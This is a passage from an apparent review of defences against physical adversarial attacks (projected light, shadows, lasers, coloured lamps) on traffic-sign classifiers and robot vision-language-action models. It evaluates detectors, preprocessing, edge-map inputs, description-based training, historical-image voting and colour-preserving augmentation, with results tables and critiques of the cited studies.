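A system can also try to detect an attack instead of resisting it. SentiNet, a detector built for physical attacks, relies on the fact that a printed patch usually has a strong influence on the label from a small area. Lovisotto and colleagues describe how it checks a picture:

1. It computes a saliency map, which marks the regions that contributed most to the label.
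2. It cuts out the most influential region and pastes it onto a set of ordinary pictures, then counts how many of them change to the suspicious label.
3. It pastes a meaningless pattern of the same shape onto the same pictures and measures how confident the network remains.

The third step accounts for the size of the region. Suppose a small flower-shaped patch makes the network classify a stop sign as a warning sign. When the flower is pasted onto 100 other signs, the network labels most of them as warning signs too, while a checkerboard of the same shape hardly affects them. SentiNet uses that combination to detect the patch. The influential region of an ordinary stop sign may cover most of its face. Pasting it onto other signs also changes many labels, but it covers so much of each sign that a checkerboard of that size lowers the network's confidence as well. SentiNet measures both effects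 on harmless pictures and fits a curve around their normal range.

SLAP's pattern covers the whole sign, so the regions that most influence the classifier behave much like those of an unaltered sign. The attack evaded SentiNet in 93% to 100% of frames, across both classifiers, all five light levels and two kinds of meaningless pattern. Lovisotto and colleagues say they used 100 frames for each test, but the percentages fit 191 or 198 frames. They had to replace SentiNet's original saliency method because its map for these small networks was only four cells by four.

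SLAP was not designed to evade SentiNet, so an attacker would not need to know about the detector to evade it. The result may not apply to all light-based attacks, because Lovisotto and colleagues tested only projections. A laser spot, for example, is small and concentrated, much like the patches SentiNet was built to find.

### Altering the picture before classification

Input randomisation resizes each picture slightly at random and pads it back to a fixed size. It can defeat a digital attack that depends on exact pixel positions. SLAP averages over many sizes and angles when it computes its patterns, so they already have to work despite such changes. As expected, randomisation did nothing against them at 120 lux.

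At 600 lux, randomisation was harmful, raising Gtsrb-CNN's failures from 12.79% to 51.37%. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers having seen too few resized and shifted signs in training. In dim light, the projection already fooled the networks in nearly every frame, so randomisation could add few errors. In brighter light, the projection was much less effective, and the errors caused by randomisation became visible. A test on the sign with the projector off would have measured those errors directly, but the results do not include one.

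Evidence from newer networks supports this explanation. In a 2026 study of stored attack images, MohajerAnsari and colleagues found that random resizing and padding lowered the accuracy of two ResNets on unaltered German signs by 22 to 23 percentage points. Two transformer networks lost only 3 to 4 points. The defence also made all four networks less accurate under shadows.

The same study tested several other ways of processing a picture. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy from each one under simulated shadows on German signs.

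| Processing | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | −11.8 | −8.2 | −8.0 | −0.8 |
| Median filter | −12.8 | −12.8 | −9.7 | −5.8 |
| Fewer brightness levels | −0.3 | −0.2 | +2.3 | −2.9 |
| Random resizing and padding | −29.4 | −27.6 | −14.5 | −11.5 |
| Histogram equalisation | 0.0 | 0.0 | +3.0 | +4.5 |

Compression and median filtering remove fine noise, such as the noise a digital attack might add. A shadow is a large, even area, so neither removes it, and both make the sign's small details harder to read. Histogram equalisation spreads out the brightness values in a picture, which is closer to correcting the light. It was the only one of the five defences that did not lower accuracy for any network. These tests replayed shadows computed on GTSRB-CNN, so even the small gains might disappear if an attacker searched for new shadows.

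### Giving the classifier a map of edges

A defence from 2022 keeps the original picture and adds a second version that a shadow should hardly change. Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, used adaptive thresholding, which compares each pixel with its immediate surroundings. The result is white if the pixel is brighter than a local threshold T, and black otherwise. T is a weighted average of the brightness s of the nearby pixels:

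$$T=\sum_{q\in N}G_q\,s_q$$

N is the 3 by 3 block of pixels around the point, q is one pixel in that block, and the weights G give the nearest pixels the most influence. Suppose a pixel on the edge of a letter has a brightness of 80 and its surroundings average 70, so it becomes white. A shadow that multiplies both by 0.43 reduces them to 34.4 and 30.1, and the pixel is still white. The map changes mainly along the border of the shadow, where lit and unlit pixels meet.

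Wang and colleagues feed this map to the network as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue, and they also tested a conventional edge map in its place. For each map, they retrained GTSRB-CNN on pictures with and without random shadows, and with and without rotations and shifts. They then re-ran Zhong and colleagues' attack on the retrained networks. The table shows the share of attacks that failed, averaged over five trials.

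| Defence | k = 0.20 (dark) | k = 0.43 | k = 0.70 (faint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 9.5% | 33.3% |
| Random-shadow training | 15.9% | 28.4% | 55.3% |
| Threshold map | 73.8% | 76.6% | 78.6% |
| Edge map | 75.4% | 78.0% | 85.5% |

This is the strongest result against an attack that searched again on the defended model, and the defence lowered ordinary accuracy by only about one percentage point. The improvement is largest for the darkest shadows. The edge map did better than the threshold map at every darkness, although Wang and colleagues had expected it to do worse in dark shadows because it looked noisier.

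They also report that the maps make the attack slower, with an average of 355 to 456 queries at k = 0.43, compared with 126 for random-shadow training. But Zhong and colleagues give 126 as the figure for the undefended network and 465 for the network trained on random shadows, so the maps do not appear to raise the number of queries beyond what random-shadow training achieves.

The search needed only the classifier's outputs, so the defence did not succeed merely by hiding gradients. However, the experiments used the original attack, which casts a plain triangular shadow. An attacker who knew about the map might choose a shadow whose border runs along a digit or adds a false stroke to it, and a shadow with more corners would allow more false edges. The experiments also do not separate the effect of the map from the effect of the extra rotations and shifts in training.

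Wang and colleagues say the protection is insufficient for critical tasks such as reading road signs, because about one attack in five still succeeded. They did not test real shadows, lasers or projectors. A detailed projected pattern could also fill the map with false edges.

### Training with written descriptions

LAMDA, the method that MohajerAnsari and colleagues propose in the same 2026 study, uses no shadows or lights in training. Its starting point was their observation that vision-language models often read altered signs correctly. A vision-language model first describes each kind of sign in words, such as "octagonal red sign; mandatory stop". A text encoder, which turns words into lists of numbers, converts these descriptions and the signs' names into fixed targets. The sign classifier then trains on a sum of three errors:

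$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+\mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{proto}}$$

The first term is the ordinary classification error. The second pulls the network's internal representation of a picture towards the description of the correct sign. The third uses the names to give partial credit to similar signs, so confusing two speed limits counts as a smaller mistake than confusing a speed limit with a stop sign. The classifier no longer needs the text targets after training, so it runs as fast as before.

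MohajerAnsari and colleagues set λ and μ to 1 and tested LAMDA on four networks and two sets of signs.

| Signs and attack | Accuracy without LAMDA | Accuracy with LAMDA |
|---|---|---|
| German, shadow | 57–71% | 66–76% |
| German, added light | 71–76% | 75–79% |
| US, shadow | 58–62% | 65–70% |
| US, added light | 41–48% | 45–55% |

The defence raised accuracy in every combination of network, signs and attack, which none of the nine other defences in the study did. The content of the descriptions appears to matter. In a control test, irrelevant text lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on shadowed German signs by 6.4 percentage points, whereas the real descriptions raised it by 12.5.

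The protected networks still misread about half of the US signs under added light. With LAMDA, all four networks have the same reported accuracy on unaltered German signs, 99.99%, which is surprising because they started between 96.0% and 99.5%.

The attack images were computed on GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN, not on the protected networks, and MohajerAnsari and colleagues leave testing against attackers with direct access to those networks for future work. They also excluded adversarial training from the comparison, so it is unclear whether written descriptions help more than training on random shadows. Their only physical test used a printed patch, not real light or shadows. In that test, 12 of 16 photographs were classified correctly with LAMDA and 6 without it.

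### Comparing the sign with older pictures

*Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (Etim, 2024) proposes comparing a sign with older images of it, since an attacker can't change how the sign looked in the past. The car uses its location to fetch three older street-level photographs of the same sign. LISA-CNN classifies these and the current picture, and the system uses the most common label.

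The test covered five US signs: stop, pedestrian crossing, yield, merge and turn right. Simulated shadows made the undefended classifier mislabel all five, with 78% to 94% confidence. The vote labelled all five correctly. A version of LISA-CNN trained on random shadows, as Zhong and colleagues suggest, labelled only the stop and yield signs correctly, even though the shadows had not been optimised against it.

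The perfect score follows from the design, because three correct old pictures always outvote one wrong new one. The experiment therefore tested only whether LISA-CNN could correctly classify 15 clear photographs taken between 2016 and 2022, which it did with confidence between 68% and 95%. No light-based attack on the current sign could change the result, however well the attacker knew the defence.

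Because the older photographs can outvote the car's own camera, this defence can misread a sign that has changed. If a speed limit has dropped from 35 to 25 since the last photograph, three old pictures showing 35 outvote the current one showing 25. The defence also has no older pictures to use for new signs or temporary signs at roadworks. Etim suggests a warning when the current picture disagrees with the old ones, but the warning would not distinguish an attack from a replaced sign.

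The method also needs an internet connection or stored pictures, and an accurate location. Etim assumes that the attacker cannot falsify the car's satellite positioning. Some pictures from the automatic service were too coarse to classify reliably, so someone had to capture sharper versions by hand.

Comparing successive video frames gives less protection, because an attack can produce the same wrong label in nearly every frame, as Zhong and colleagues' shadow did in daylight. Voting across frames may work better against a brief laser flash, but the laser studies did not test this.

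There is even less evidence on other sensors. Solanki and colleagues found that fixed laser patterns disturbed a system that combined camera images with lidar, so a second sensor does not automatically correct the first. Kühr and colleagues propose a filter that blocks near-infrared light, together with software to detect their infrared attack. The filter lets visible light through, so it would not stop a projector, a visible laser or a shadow.

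### When resistance to light costs colour vision

A model can become robust to coloured light by learning to ignore colour. Watanabe and colleagues found this while defending robot models against FLARE, their attack with a single coloured lamp. They retrained SmolVLA on pictures with random changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The hue could shift to any other hue, so a red ball might appear green or blue.

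In simulation, the defence seemed to protect the model almost completely. Under the optimised lamp, the undefended model failed in every episode, while the retrained model succeeded in 47% to 93% of episodes, depending on the set of tasks. This was close to the retrained model's results in normal light.

Removing all colour from the camera images cut the undefended model's success rate from 58–89% to 0–10%. The retrained model's success rate hardly changed. On one set of tasks, it was 89.8% in colour and 90.5% in greyscale. The simulated tasks rarely require a robot to tell apart objects that differ only in colour, so the model could ignore colour without lowering its test scores.

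The loss became obvious when a real robot had to pick up a red or a blue ball as instructed. Watanabe and colleagues compared the retrained model with a third version, ChromaGuard, which they trained with the same random changes except those to hue.

| SmolVLA's training | One ball, normal light | One ball, lamp | Choose by colour, normal light | Choose by colour, lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random changes | 67.5% | 0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
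| Random changes including hue | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| ChromaGuard | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |

The model trained on random hues succeeded in 39 of 80 trials in normal light and took the wrong ball in 37, which is about as well as it would do by guessing. ChromaGuard never took the wrong ball in normal light. In a harder test with red and pink objects, ChromaGuard succeeded in 82.5% of trials in normal light and 72.5% under the lamp. The model trained on random hues succeeded in 50.0% in normal light.

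ChromaGuard resists a coloured lamp even though its training never changed the hue, and the reason is unclear. The camera's automatic colour correction may have removed part of the tint, or the lamp may have interfered mainly by changing brightness and saturation. ChromaGuard also cannot make a model distinguish colours if it could not already do so. The larger model, π0.5, often took the wrong ball before any retraining, and with ChromaGuard it still chose correctly only about half the time.

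In simulation, the optimised lamp harmed the retrained model no more than random lamps did. Watanabe and colleagues do not make clear whether they searched for a new lamp setting against each retrained model or reused one found on the original, so this result could mean either that a new search found no weakness or that they never ran one. They also kept the lamp constant within each trial, and say they did not test changing light or attacks that respond to the robot's movements.
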